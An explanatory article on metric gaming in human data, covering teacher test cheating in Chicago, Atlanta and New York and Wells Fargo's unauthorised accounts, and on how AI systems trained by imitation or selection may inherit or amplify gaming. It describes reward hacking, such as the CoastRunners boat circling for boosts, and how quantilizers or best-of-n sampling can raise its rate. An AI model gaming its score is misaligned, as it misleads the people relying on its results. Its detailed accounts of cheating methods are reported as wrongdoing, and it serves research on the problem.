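# Metric gaming and rule-breaking in recorded human behaviour, and what AI systems learn from it

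## How human gaming enters the data that AI systems imitate

Metric gaming means raising a measured score in ways that do not serve the purpose of the measure. People do it when money, a job or a prize depends on a number, and some of this gaming is recorded in text, databases and video. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that learn by imitation learn from such records. The rate at which people game when they have the chance can differ greatly from the share of the resulting data that contains gaming.

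A small example of metric gaming comes from Hacktoberfest, a yearly event that encourages people to contribute to open-source software (programs whose code anyone may read and propose changes to). According to *Overcoming spam during Hacktoberfest*, anyone who made four accepted pull requests, or proposed changes to a project's files, received a free T-shirt. In 2020 one person sent the maintainers of the HTML standard, which defines the language of web pages, a pull request that added the heading "Great Work" to their introductory page. The change improved nothing, but the organisers based the reward on the number of pull requests. A YouTube video showed how to make such requests, and thousands of people learned the method that year.

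### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

In the 1970s a psychologist and an economist each turned observations of this kind into a general rule. Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how governments evaluate social programmes, described two laws. He wrote that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more "corruption pressures" act on the indicator, and the more the indicator tends to distort the social process it is meant to monitor.

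Campbell's police example, which he took from the sociologist Jerome Skolnick, involves damage to both the measure and the work being measured. Some American police departments had to answer for their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes they solved. Officers could raise it by not recording a complaint until they had solved the crime, which made the rate inaccurate. Plea bargains could also raise the rate, but they damaged criminal justice itself, because a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more old, unsolved burglaries. Skolnick believed that many of these confessions were false. Campbell took this evidence seriously but conceded that most of what he had was anecdotal.

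Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. Charles Goodhart, a longtime adviser at the Bank of England, recounts its history in a first-person account, *Goodhart's law* (2018). In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply, and each country tended to pick the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships between money and income had broken down, and the breakdown looked worst for the measures the banks had picked. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant it as a throwaway line and based it on limited observation. Marilyn Strathern gave the law its best-known wording in 1997, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

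Goodhart's law and Campbell's law overlap, but Goodhart's needs no dishonesty. *What Is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) illustrates this with wedding rings. Ring sales in April predict weddings in June and, less reliably, births a year or so later. If a government restricts ring sales to reduce births, couples marry without rings or have children without marrying. Sales then no longer predict weddings or births as they did, although nobody has cheated or tampered with a figure. Campbell was concerned with people who distort the indicator, or distort their work to suit it. Goodhart comes close to this concern when he observes that authorities who have set a target may overlook manipulation so that they can claim success. The people who keep a record can therefore have a motive to leave its errors uncorrected.

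Later theorists took the idea apart further. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of unsolved problems in the theory of AI agents, describe four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law:

- regressional, where the measure correlates only imperfectly with the goal, so that the top scorers disappoint on average;
- extremal, where hard optimisation leaves the range in which the correlation held;
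- causal, where raising the measure does nothing for the goal because the link between them was never of that kind;
- adversarial, where someone deliberately manipulates the measure.

The wedding rings example is a causal failure, and the clearance rates example is an adversarial one. Almost all metric gaming by people is adversarial.

AI theorists have also borrowed both men's names but changed what they refer to. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) describes a "Goodhart regime", in which an agent moves its effort towards whatever a fixed evaluation measures, and a "Campbell regime", in which what the evaluation covers depends on the agent's abilities and actions. Better evaluation helps in the Goodhart regime but may fail in the Campbell regime, because a capable agent could degrade the evaluation faster than anyone improves it. The paper presents this as a conjecture.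 Its labels do not quite fit the history, since one of Campbell's own examples would count as the Goodhart regime. When managers rated employment-office staff by placements, the staff concentrated on the clients who were easiest to place.

### From lawful gaming to falsification

Gaming ranges from lawful conduct to crime. In a police force under pressure over its clearance rate, a commander who moves detectives from hard cases to easy ones games the rate without breaking any rule. Rule circumvention means reaching a forbidden or unintended result by a route that the rule does not name or that nobody checks. For example, an officer might talk a victim out of making a formal complaint, so the rule about recording complaints never applies. Cheating means breaking a rule that one knows applies, as when an officer who has a duty to record a complaint leaves it in a drawer until the case is solved.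 Falsification means putting something in the record that one knows is untrue, such as a confession to a burglary that the prisoner did not commit. This may be a criminal offence, depending on the record and the country.

The boundaries between these kinds of conduct are blurry, and an act can cross one when someone changes a rule. The "Great Work" pull request falls towards the lawful end, since it contained no false statement and hid nothing. The distinctions matter mostly for counting. A survey about falsification will miss people like the commander and the persuasive officer, who may well be more common, and the rate of one kind of conduct is weak evidence of the rate of another.

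### How a system learns by imitation

Imitation learning trains a system to reproduce what people wrote or did in recorded examples. The examples can be steering movements, keystrokes in a video game, or text.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the one that did come next more probable. Over a very large amount of text, this pulls the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the data. If 3 in 100 texts that begin in a certain way go on to a gamed result, a model that had learned perfectly would continue that way 3 times in 100. The relevant frequency is the one among texts with similar beginnings, so gaming could be rare in the data as a whole but common after the words "how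 I got my free T-shirt". A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model.

Post-training covers the later stages of training, which shape the model into an assistant or an agent. Part of it is again imitation, as when people write example answers and the system learns to copy them. Another part is reinforcement learning, in which the system makes many attempts, a person or a program scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Reinforcement learning can produce gaming with no human example to copy. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, recalls a system that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by driving in a small circle to hit the same boost repeatedly, never completing the race. Researchers usually call this reward hacking, meaning that an AI system scores well on a task without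 doing what its designers intended. An AI system that games its score may therefore have learned to do so from people, from its own trial and error, or from a mixture of the two that is hard to separate afterwards.

### Described, demonstrated and concealed conduct

The case of Skolnick's burglar can enter a dataset in three ways. A book or news story about false confessions is described conduct, because the text reports, explains or condemns the gaming. A transcript of the bargaining session would be demonstrated conduct, because it records the gaming itself. The police file that lists the old burglaries as solved is concealed conduct, because it presents a false result as genuine.

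An imitator could learn different things in each case. From the news story, a model learns to write news stories. It also learns that the trick exists, roughly how it works, and how people talk about those who get caught. The story doesn't contain the act itself for the model to copy, though some descriptions come close to instructions, as a transcript of the Hacktoberfest video would.

The most direct case is data that record people gaming a metric or breaking a rule, because a model that imitates the record repeats the act. What the model learns also depends on what else the record includes. A maintainer who received the "Great Work" pull request could reject it and label it as spam. A model can learn that such changes get rejected if the training data keep the label. If the data include only the proposed changes, they show the pull request as an example of what programmers do, with no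 sign that anyone objected.

When officers conceal their gaming, nothing in a single police file shows that it is false, so an imitator cannot learn from that file that officers cheat. It can still learn the false content, for example that burglars, once caught, tend to confess to long strings of earlier break-ins. If asked to draft a clearance report, a system trained on such files would produce inflated figures without any step that resembled a decision to deceive. Concealment also makes any count of gaming in a dataset unreliable, because the counter mistakes concealed cases for honest ones.

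### From opportunity rate to data share

The opportunity rate, *r*, is the share of occasions offering both a motive and a chance to game on which people do game. The data share, *s*, is the share of examples in a dataset that contain gaming. Recording connects them. Suppose people meet *N* such occasions. They game on *rN* of them and act honestly on (1 − *r*)*N*. Let *a* be the chance that a gamed occasion leaves a record in the dataset and *b* the chance that an honest one does. The dataset then holds *raN* gamed records and (1 − *r*)*bN* honest ones, and *N* cancels:

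*s* = *ra* / (*ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*)

The formula multiplies the odds of gaming by the ratio of *a* to *b*, so only that ratio matters. At an opportunity rate of 5%, the data share is about 34% if gaming is ten times likelier than honest conduct to leave a record, and about 0.5% if it is ten times less likely. Both ratios are illustrative rather than measured.

| Opportunity rate | Data share if gaming is ten times likelier to leave a record | Data share if equally likely | Data share if ten times less likely |
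|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2% | 1% | 0.10% |
| 5% | 34% | 5% | 0.52% |
| 20% | 71% | 20% | 2.4% |

Uncertainty about the recording ratio also makes it hard to infer how often people gamed from how often gaming appears in the data. If a researcher finds gaming in 5% of a dataset's examples, and knows only that the ratio lies between one tenth and ten, people may have gamed on anywhere from about 0.5% to about 34% of occasions. If some records exist in many copies, as a widely reprinted story does, *a* and *b* become the average number of copies per occasion and the arithmetic stays the same.

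Described and demonstrated conduct need separate calculations because their recording ratios differ. In the case of Hacktoberfest, the code-hosting site ordinarily keeps both rejected and good pull requests on view, so in a collection of pull requests *a* and *b* are close to equal, and the data share should be close to the opportunity rate. Blog posts about the event have a lopsided ratio because hardly anyone writes about an unremarkable pull request (the general term for such a gap is reporting bias). If a model were trained only on the posts, most of the pull requests described in its data would be spam.

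Counts from DigitalOcean, the cloud-computing company that runs the event, were much lower. *#Shitoberfest*, a blog post, quotes the company's statement that maintainers had marked at least 4% of participants' pull requests as invalid or spam by the afternoon of 1 October 2020. DigitalOcean then changed the rules to include only projects that opted in. For those projects, it later reported 621,104 pull requests and 9,598 with a spam or invalid label, about 1.5 per hundred. Neither figure is the opportunity rate. Both depend on maintainers applying a label, so some gaming went uncounted, and the later figure leaves out projects that never opted in.

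### Why the share matters

A system that only imitated people would game metrics about as often as the people in its data did in similar situations. Developers usually want something better than the average human attempt, so they select for high scores, which can make a rare act much more common. The quantilizer, a design that the researcher Jessica Taylor proposed, puts an exact limit on that increase. It starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action if the system only imitated. It ranks those actions by score, keeps the top fraction *q*, and picks from that fraction at random. Keeping a fraction *q* of the probability scales up what remains by 1/*q*, so an act that had probability *p* can rise to at most *p*/*q*. For example, if *p* is 0.1% and *q* is 1%, a million draws from the base distribution would include the act about 1,000 times. The top 1% holds 10,000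 draws, so if all 1,000 are among them, the quantilizer picks the act 10% of the time.

The limit is a remote worst case for most acts, but it is closer to the expected result for gaming, because successful gaming earns a high score by definition and so tends to land in the top fraction. A low share of gaming in the data therefore gives less protection than it seems to. If the 0.52% in the table were also the probability of gaming on some task, a 1% quantilizer could game on up to 52% of its attempts. The same problem affects simpler methods. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an online essay, points out that sampling from a model many times and keeping the best result approximates a quantilizer. If each sample has a 0.1% chance of being gamed, and gaming always outscores honest work, the best of 100 samples will be a gamed one about 9.5% of the time.

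Harm scales in the same way. According to *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of Taylor's work, a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% of actions has an expected harm at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and one that picks from the top 1% at most 100 times. Carey applies the result to human demonstrations. If the average demonstration does hidden harm *k* (harm that the score leaves out), a quantilizer that picks from the top fraction *q* of actions does average hidden harm of at most *k*/*q*. Human gaming adds to *k*, with an act of probability *p* and harm *L* contributing *pL*. The guarantee covers cases where the score overrates actions, but it gives no useful assurance where the score may underrate them without limit.

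Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using between 380 and 3,835 recorded human attempts for each. Systems that simply maximised the score gamed it on all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better than these systems by the designer's true standard. A quantilizer with *q* = 1% clearly beat plain imitation at making a one-legged figure hop, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. These results from toy problems support the claim that limited selection leads to less gaming than full optimisation, but they give much less reason to think that it improves on copying people.

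All of this assumes a trustworthy base distribution, and Demski and Garrabrant ask where one would come from. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* proposes training a model on human writing and prompting it to answer as a good person would. The essay acknowledges that the model might instead produce someone who "isn't so good" but thinks of themselves as good, and who therefore still fits the prompt. A commenter on the essay expected the trade-off between selection and safety to matter fairly little, and thought the larger weakness was that the training distribution was not safe to begin with.

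## Teachers who altered test answers in Chicago and Atlanta

School testing is one of the few fields in which researchers have estimated, without relying on confessions, how often people cheat on a measure. Many children take the same multiple-choice test, a machine reads their answer sheets, and most of the children take a similar test a year later. An adult who changes the answers can leave traces in those data even if nobody saw them do it.

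### What depended on the scores

Chicago's elementary schools used the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a national test of reading and mathematics. After the district's leadership changed in 1996, schools with low reading scores went on probation and faced reconstitution, in which a district can replace a school's staff. Children in certain grades had to reach a minimum score to move up to the next grade. Jacob and Levitt (2002), in *Rotten Apples*, regard these as fairly minor changes in what teachers stood to lose, and note that the district had not reconstituted any elementary school.

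Staff also had easy access to the test. The papers reached each school a week or two early, and the principal or a test coordinator kept them. After the test, teachers or administrators "cleaned" the answer sheets by erasing stray marks and darkening faint ones, so it was normal to see an adult erasing marks on a child's answer sheet. The coordinator then took the sheets to the central office.

Atlanta attached more consequences to its test scores than Chicago did. The district set yearly targets for every school and grade, based mainly on Georgia's Criterion-Referenced Competency Test. If a school met 70% of its targets, every employee from the bus drivers to the principal received a bonus between $50 and $2,000. Principals who missed their targets for three years could expect to lose their jobs, and the superintendent, Beverly Hall, replaced 90% of them during her tenure. These details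 come from *Georgia investigation into cheating in Atlanta Public Schools*, which the governor's special investigators (two former prosecutors and a former police officer) delivered to him on 30 June 2011.

### How Jacob and Levitt looked for altered answers

Jacob and Levitt had pupils' answers to every test question in grades 3 to 7 in Chicago between 1993 and 2000. They did not have the paper answer sheets, so they could not look for erasures. Instead, they searched for classes that had both an extreme rise and subsequent fall in scores and extremely unlikely patterns of answers.

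The reasoning about scores is simple. A good teacher's pupils keep much of what they learned, whereas pupils whose answers somebody changed have learned nothing extra and should do badly the following year. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class by its average gain this year (*g*, from 0 for the smallest gain to 1 for the largest) and by the gain the same pupils made the next year (*h*). They then calculated

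*SCORE* = *g*² + (1 − *h*)²

Squaring gives extra weight to the extremes. A class in the middle of both rankings gets 0.5, while a class at the 95th percentile one year and the 5th the next gets about 1.8, close to the maximum of 2.

For the answers, they first estimated how likely each child was to choose A, B, C or D on each question, given the child's past and future scores and background. They then ranked every class on four measures:

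- the least likely block of identical answers that any group of pupils gave to consecutive questions;
- how closely pupils' answers matched across the whole test;
- how unevenly that matching was spread, since a teacher who alters a few questions makes the answers agree on those and leaves the rest alone;
- how often pupils missed easy questions and got hard ones right, compared with other pupils who had the same total score.

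The sum of the four squared ranks measures how suspicious a class's answers are. In one class whose answers Jacob and Levitt print in full, more than half the pupils gave the same answers to nine consecutive hard questions near the end of the test. The class's scores rose by 1.7 school years on average, compared with 0.9 for all classes, and fell the following year. Only the pupils who shared those answers had the large rise and fall.

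Some honest classes will look extreme on both measures by luck, so the last step subtracts them. Let *N* be the number of classes and *H* the number that are high on both measures. Let *S* and *A* be the shares of honest classes that would be high on scores and on answers. If the two measures are unrelated in honest classes, the number of cheating classes is at least

*H* − *N* × *A* × *S*

For example, if 5% of 1,000 honest classes were high on each measure, about 2.5 classes should be high on both. If 15 were high on both, the excess would be 12.5. Jacob and Levitt could not observe honest classes directly, so they estimated *S* from classes whose answers were only slightly more suspicious than average (the 50th to 75th percentile), and *A* from classes in the same percentile range for scores.

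The method's weak point is its assumption that the middle of the distribution predicts its edge. If some honest style of teaching produced both odd answers and short-lived gains, the method would count it as cheating. Jacob and Levitt shuffled pupils into imaginary classes and found no sign of cheating there, which rules out a fault in the arithmetic. But shuffling also breaks up any effect of a shared teacher, so it cannot rule out an unusual teaching style. Their comparison of topics is stronger evidence against that explanation. The suspect classes were no more likely than others to have their oddest answers bunched in one topic, such as fractions, which would be expected if the teacher had drilled that topic.

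### How many classes, and which ones

Jacob and Levitt estimated that adults cheated in 1.1% to 2.1% of classes on any one of the four tests (reading and three mathematics sections), and in 3.4% to 5.6% of classes on at least one test in a given year, depending on the cutoffs used. Their headline figure is a minimum of 4–5%, or about 200 classes a year.

They call the 4–5% estimate a minimum because their method misses a lot of cheating. They tested it by changing pupils' recorded answers to simulate cheating. When they corrected three answers per pupil for a quarter of the class, the method flagged fewer than 4% of the altered classes. When they corrected six answers per pupil for half the class, it caught just over half of the crude alterations (consecutive questions) and over a third of the careful ones (scattered questions). It caught about 90% only when they corrected nine answers for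 every pupil. It would also have flagged nearly 40% of honest teachers whose classes made the same gain, although only about one class in 1,000 gained that much. False alarms raise the estimate, so "at least 4–5%" is reasonable but not guaranteed.

The estimate also covers only one kind of conduct. Jacob and Levitt did not count teachers who gave extra time, and they deliberately excluded another practice that seemed common in the data. In some classes, almost every pupil's answer sheet ended in a long run of Bs or of alternating Bs and Cs, which suggests that a teacher filled in the blanks or told the pupils to. The test had no penalty for guessing, so this could only help scores, and a teacher could defend it as test-taking strategy. Gaming in the wider sense was therefore more common than 4–5%, by an unknown amount.

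Because nearly every class took the test and adults handled its papers, the figure shows roughly how often serious answer-changing occurred when there was an opportunity for it. The rate varied with the motives in each class, however. After the 1996 reforms, it rose sharply in classes with many low-achieving pupils but not in the others. It was lower in classes with many special-education or bilingual pupils, whose scores did not count in the official results.

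Teachers also seem to have cheated more where it was easier. Cheating was most common in third grade, the only grade in which teachers could test their own pupils. It was less common in mixed-grade classes, where two different exams were running at once, and on the mathematics section in the middle of the answer sheet, which was hard to alter quickly. A class that cheated on one other test was about ten times as likely as the average class to have cheated on a given test. These patterns fit deliberate cheating better than a statistical accident.

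### The 2002 retest

The best check on Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt's research came when Arne Duncan, who ran Chicago's schools, read it and invited them to help choose classes for retesting. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) reports the results for 117 classes that took a different version of the test three to four weeks after the original, supervised by specially trained staff. Jacob and Levitt suspected cheating in 76 of the classes: 51 had both suspicious answers and large gains, 21 had suspicious answers alone, and four were the subject of anonymous tips. The rest were controls, which either had large gains and ordinary answers or were picked at random.

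A typical pupil gains about 15 points a year on the test scale. In reading, classes with suspicious answers and large gains lost 16.2 points on the retest, more than a year's progress. Classes with suspicious answers but no large gains lost 8.8. Classes with large gains and ordinary answers improved slightly, and the randomly chosen classes, for which reading and mathematics were pooled, lost 2.3. Pupils knew that the retest did not count, but if they had stopped trying, the control classes should have had similar losses. The gap was narrower in mathematics, where both groups with suspicious answers lost more than 10 points and the control classes with large gains lost 3.3.

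The retest shows that the method can tell inflated gains from real ones among classes at the extremes. It does not confirm the 4–5% rate, because the researchers chose most of the classes for looking suspicious and had too few random ones to estimate it. The retest led to investigations of 29 classes. Before that, Jacob and Levitt knew of only one case in a decade in which the district had disciplined anyone for cheating on this test.

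### The Atlanta investigation

In Atlanta the evidence began with erasures. The Georgia Governor's Office of Student Achievement had a testing company, CTB McGraw-Hill, scan the answer sheets from the spring 2009 test and count how often a wrong answer had given way to a right one. The company flagged any class whose count was at least three standard deviations above the state average. (The standard deviation measures how widely classes normally vary.)

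The state investigators put the odds of reaching that level by chance at 1 in 370, but that figure also counts classes with unusually few corrections. The chance of unusually many is about 1 in 740, assuming a bell curve. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that the analysis covered 152,986 classrooms, so chance alone could account for about 200 flagged classes. One flagged class therefore proves little, but many in the same school are hard to explain innocently. The company flagged more than 20% of classes in 52 of the 90 Atlanta elementary and middle schools that gave the test, but in only 54 of roughly 1,800 schools elsewhere in Georgia.

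After more than 2,100 interviews, investigators concluded that cheating had occurred in 44 of the 56 schools they examined. They named 178 educators, including 38 principals, and 82 of the 178 confessed. Teachers had erased and corrected answers after the test, pointed to the right answer, or stressed it while reading questions aloud to the youngest children. At Parks Middle School, a teacher admitted opening the sealed test booklets with a razor blade, copying them, and resealing the plastic wrapping with a lighter. The share of eighth-graders there who met the mathematics standard had risen from 24% to 86% in one year.

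The 2010 results support the conclusion. By then the erasure study was public and the state had sent monitors to some schools. The share of flagged classes at Parks fell from 89.5% to 4%. At Cook Elementary, where the investigators found that the principal had coordinated cheating, 40.7% of classes were flagged in 2009. He then moved to a school without monitors, where the share rose from 3.9% to 19.4% while Cook's fell to 5%. Some principals suggested that pupils had become afraid to erase, but the changes at these two schools make that explanation less likely.

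Almost every teacher who confessed spoke of pressure to meet the targets. Principals threatened teachers with dismissal, and one made a teacher crawl under a table at a staff meeting because her pupils had scored badly. Several people who reported cheating were themselves investigated. The targets also rose each year from the previous year's results, so false scores raised the level that the next class had to reach. This added to the pressure to cheat that Campbell's law describes. The investigators thought that fear led to far more cheating than money did, and that the bonuses gave people little reason to cheat.

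The bonuses were nevertheless central to the criminal case. Prosecutors argued that educators had collected bonuses and raises because of false scores, and charged them under a racketeering law that states normally use against organised crime. *A Cheating Scandal Rocked Atlanta* (Mitchell, 2017) reports that the investigation led to 35 indictments. Many of the accused made plea agreements, and 11 former educators were found guilty of racketeering. Hall, whom prosecutors called the ringleader, denied the charge and died in March 2015 before she could stand trial. One of the 11, a former principal, received a year in prison and four on probation, although prosecutors never tied her directly to the cheating at her school. She maintained her innocence, and in December 2017 she and many of the other ten were still appealing.

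### Why 78.6% is not a cheating rate

The 44 schools make up 78.6% of the 56 that the state examined. This percentage mostly shows how often suspicion was justified, not what share of all Atlanta schools cheated, because the state did not pick the schools at random. Audits had flagged 58 Atlanta schools for irregular results, according to the Office of Governor Sonny Perdue, who ordered the inquiry.

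Dividing by all 90 schools gives 49%, but this assumes that nobody cheated in the other 34, which is doubtful. Two educators at Jackson Elementary confessed even though fewer than 4% of its classes had been flagged, so cheating could occur in a school with few erasures. The result also cannot be generalized to other districts, because Atlanta drew attention for being extreme. The same Georgia Governor's Special Investigators found cheating in all 11 schools they examined in Dougherty County, which had the next-highest share of flagged classes in Georgia, but that does not mean every school in the state cheated.

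Counting schools is also a poor way to measure how much cheating took place. Cleveland Elementary is among the 44 because one teacher admitted prompting pupils to recheck wrong answers, and it counts the same as Gideons Elementary, where 12 people confessed.

A rate per teacher would be more useful, but the Atlanta investigators gave no staff total. Courthouse News reports that the district had more than 48,000 students. Assuming 15 to 20 students per teacher, Atlanta would have had between 2,400 and 3,200 teachers, and the 140 named educators who were not principals would be 4.4% to 5.8% of them. This estimate is rough because the denominator includes high-school teachers, most of whom did not give the test, and because the investigators believed that many more people had cheated than they could name. Its similarity to Chicago's 4–5% is a coincidence, since the Chicago figure is a share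 of classes rather than people.

The 178 is also not a count of people who changed answers, since it includes a principal whom the investigators faulted because he "knew or should have known" about the cheating at his school. In Dougherty County, the investigators separated the categories more clearly. They found that 49 educators had taken part in misconduct or failed in their duties, and that 18 had admitted cheating.

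### Lenient marking in New York

Score inflation was milder but much more common on New York's Regents exams, which pupils must pass to graduate from high school. Until 2012, teachers marked their own school's papers, including essays and other questions that required judgement. A pupil needed 55 points for the basic diploma or 65 for a better one. In mathematics and science, the rules required a second marking of any paper that scored between 60 and 64. This was meant to make marks accurate, but it also showed markers which pupils had just missed 65.

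Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019), in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, studied 1,629,910 exams that New York City pupils took between 2004 and 2010. They fitted a smooth curve to the number of pupils at each score, leaving out scores around the pass marks, and used it to predict how many pupils should have received those scores. The real data had a dip just below each pass mark and a spike at or just above it. The sizes of the dip and the spike each give an estimate of how many papers teachers raised to a pass, and the researchers averaged the two. The pattern is visible even without a curve, since pupils were 14 times as likely to get 65 as 64 in history, and five times as likely in English (Andrews, 2016).

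Teachers had inflated about 43.9% of the scores that would otherwise have fallen just short of a pass mark, and these inflated scores made up 5.7% of all the exams. The first figure is close to an opportunity rate, because a marker has both a reason and a chance to add points when a pupil is on 63. The second is a data share, and it is lower because most pupils scored nowhere near a pass mark. This dilution is separate from the effect of the recording ratio in the data-share formula.

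The motive seems to have differed from Chicago's. Dee and colleagues found no sign that formal incentives drove the practice. Teachers inflated 60% of near-miss scores in 2001 and 2002, before the main school-accountability systems began, and 42.4% between 2008 and 2010, when those systems were in force. In an experiment that paid schools for results, the rate was slightly lower in the paid schools (41.3%) than in the others (44.2%). The researchers think that teachers mostly wanted to spare pupils the consequences of failing. Inflation was also the norm across schools, since no sizeable group of them had a rate near zero.

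An inflated score raised a pupil's chance of graduating by 16.7 percentage points but lowered the chance of meeting the requirements for an advanced diploma by 9.8 points, probably because pupils moved on without learning the basics. The practice had continued through a decade of changing incentives. It fell by about 80% in 2011, when the state stopped schools from re-marking near misses, and ended in 2012 because teachers from other schools took over the marking.

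### What the records contain

In all these places, the score data include the results of hidden cheating, and a changed answer looks the same as one the child gave. Chicago did not correct its records even after the retest, because retest scores never went into pupils' master files.

The share of false entries also depends on whether one counts classes or answers. In the example class from Chicago, about half the pupils shared nine suspicious answers. On a test of 45 questions, that would be roughly a tenth of the class's answers. If every cheating class looked like that one, suspicious answers from the 1.1% to 2.1% of classes that cheated on a given test would make up only 0.1% to 0.2% of all the answers in the database.

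Altered scores are easier to detect in a whole dataset than individually. Nobody can tell from one Regents score of 65 whether a teacher added the last two points, but a plot of a million scores has a visible spike at 65. A model that learned to generate realistic Regents results would reproduce that spike, with too many pupils on 65 and too few on 64.

The written record consists of descriptions of the cheating, and its size is far from proportional to the amount of cheating. Chicago's estimated rate implies some 1,600 to 2,000 cheating classes in the years Jacob and Levitt studied, almost none of which led to a public case. Atlanta's scandal led to a state report of more than 800 pages, a long trial and national news coverage, though nobody appears to have counted the articles. Some of that coverage is detailed enough to work as instruction. An Atlanta Journal-Constitution article (July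 2011) describes a principal who reportedly wore gloves to avoid leaving fingerprints, transparent answer keys that staff laid over the sheets to work faster, and a weekend "changing party" at a teacher's home. It also reports the investigators' condemnation and the threat of prosecution.

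## Unauthorised accounts at Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo, one of the largest banks in the United States, counted its branch employees' sales every day, whereas Chicago and Atlanta tested their pupils once a year. From at least 2002 until 2016, thousands of those employees met their targets partly by opening accounts that customers had not asked for. The figures come from the bank, consultants it paid, and authorities that negotiated settlements with it, so they require more caution than Jacob and Levitt's.

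### The target and how it reached the branches

Cross-selling means selling more products to existing customers. Wells Fargo published a cross-sell metric, the average number of accounts and other products per household, and told investors that growth in the metric proved the strategy was working. In a 2010 letter to shareholders, the chief executive, John Stumpf, gave the goal as eight products per customer because eight "rhymed with great". The chairman of the Senate Banking Committee recalled the letter at a hearing in September 2016, published as *An Examination of Wells Fargo's Unauthorized Accounts and the Regulatory Response* (2017). The metric was 6.16 at the end of 2013.

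Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) describes how the strategy reached branch staff. Four of the bank's independent directors oversaw the investigation, and a law firm carried it out. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (2017) calls such reports only nominally independent, and notes that a firm advising shareholders had recommended votes against all four directors. The directors therefore had a reason to be lenient with the board, but less reason to play down what happened in the branches. The bank later accepted much the same account of events in the branches in a settlement with prosecutors.

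The Community Bank, the division that ran the branches, set goals for yearly growth in the number of products sold. Its leaders called these "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to meet them. The division passed the goals to the regions, which passed them to the branches, and managers ranked people against each other at every level. Frequent reports called Motivators listed the rankings. Every January a campaign raised the daily targets, and some bankers held back December accounts to count them in the new year.

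The bonuses were small. In early 2012 a banker who averaged about nine qualifying sales a day could earn $250 for the quarter, and one who averaged 13 could earn $800. Employees who admitted misconduct mentioned pressure from managers far more often than pay. That explanation is self-serving, but the investigators in Atlanta also thought that fear mattered more than money.

As in Atlanta, gaming in one year raised the next year's target, because targets were based on past sales, which included accounts that nobody used. Tolerance of such accounts began with senior management. Carrie Tolstedt, the head of the division, held up the head of the Arizona region as a model after that manager took the region from last to first in the sales rankings within two years. Some Arizona managers had taught staff to invent needs so that they could sell customers several accounts on the same day.

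### How employees met the target

The bank's own investigators used "gaming" to mean manipulating or misrepresenting sales to earn pay or meet goals. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* of February 2020 lists the main methods. Under such an agreement, prosecutors hold back charges as long as a company keeps to certain terms. Wells Fargo accepted the agreement's statement of facts as true, though it had neither admitted nor denied its federal regulators' findings in 2016.

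The basic method was to use an existing customer's details to open an account or order a card, and to forge a signature if the form needed one. Many of the other methods were ways around the bank's checks:

- Bankers received credit for a new account only if it contained money, so they moved the minimum amount from one of the customer's existing accounts or briefly deposited their own. The bank called this simulated funding.
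- The bank rewarded staff for enrolling customers in online banking, which required an active debit card, so employees ordered cards and made up the PINs.
- Bill-payment accounts counted only after a payment, so employees encouraged customers to make a token one.
- The bank surveyed customers about their service, so employees entered false phone numbers or their own email addresses to stop it from reaching unhappy ones.

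False contact details also kept customers from finding out about accounts they had not opened. According to the Justice Department, millions of customer accounts had a Wells Fargo email address, a generic wrong phone number, or the address of a branch or an employee's home.

Some employees gamed the metrics without forging anything. One branch manager's husband, two daughters, brother and father had 81 accounts between them, 24 of them in the name of a teenage daughter. Other employees presented debit cards as "coming with" an account. The Wells Fargo directors' report also describes how these practices spread as successful sellers became managers and moved between branches. One manager on the East Coast had learned to bundle products this way while working on the West Coast.

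The bank measured account quality by the share of new checking and savings accounts that received more than a trivial deposit. That share fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, then rose above 95% by 2016 as the bank cracked down. The measure is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on anyone being caught. But the bank also tied managers' pay to it, which gave employees a reason to fake deposits. The head of the Arizona region told a district manager to stay above the required 87.5%, and warned of the "opportunity costs" of having every account funded.

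### Two counts of suspect accounts

In 2015 the bank hired the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers to look for accounts that employees might have opened without permission. The firm flagged about 2.1 million of the 93.5 million accounts opened between May 2011 and mid-2015. The *Consent Order* (2016), the bank's settlement with the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, divides these into 1,534,280 deposit accounts and 565,443 credit-card applications. In August 2017 Wells Fargo (2017) announced that a wider review had flagged about 3.5 million of more than 165 million accounts.

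The announcement has enough detail to separate the effect of the new method from that of the extra years. The third row of the table is based on the assumption that the wider review covered the same 93.5 million accounts as the first, which leaves about 71.5 million reviewed for the first time.

| Accounts reviewed | Opened | Flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93.5 million, original method | May 2011 to mid-2015 | 2.1 million | 2.2% |
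| The same period, revised method | May 2011 to mid-2015 | 2.55 million | 2.7% |
| About 71.5 million more | January 2009 to May 2011, and mid-2015 to September 2016 | 981,000 | 1.4% |
| All 165 million | January 2009 to September 2016 | 3.5 million | 2.1% |

The number of flagged accounts rose by two-thirds, but the overall share of accounts flagged hardly changed. About a third of the increase came from re-examining the same period with a revised method. The rest came from other years, in which the flagged share was about half as high.

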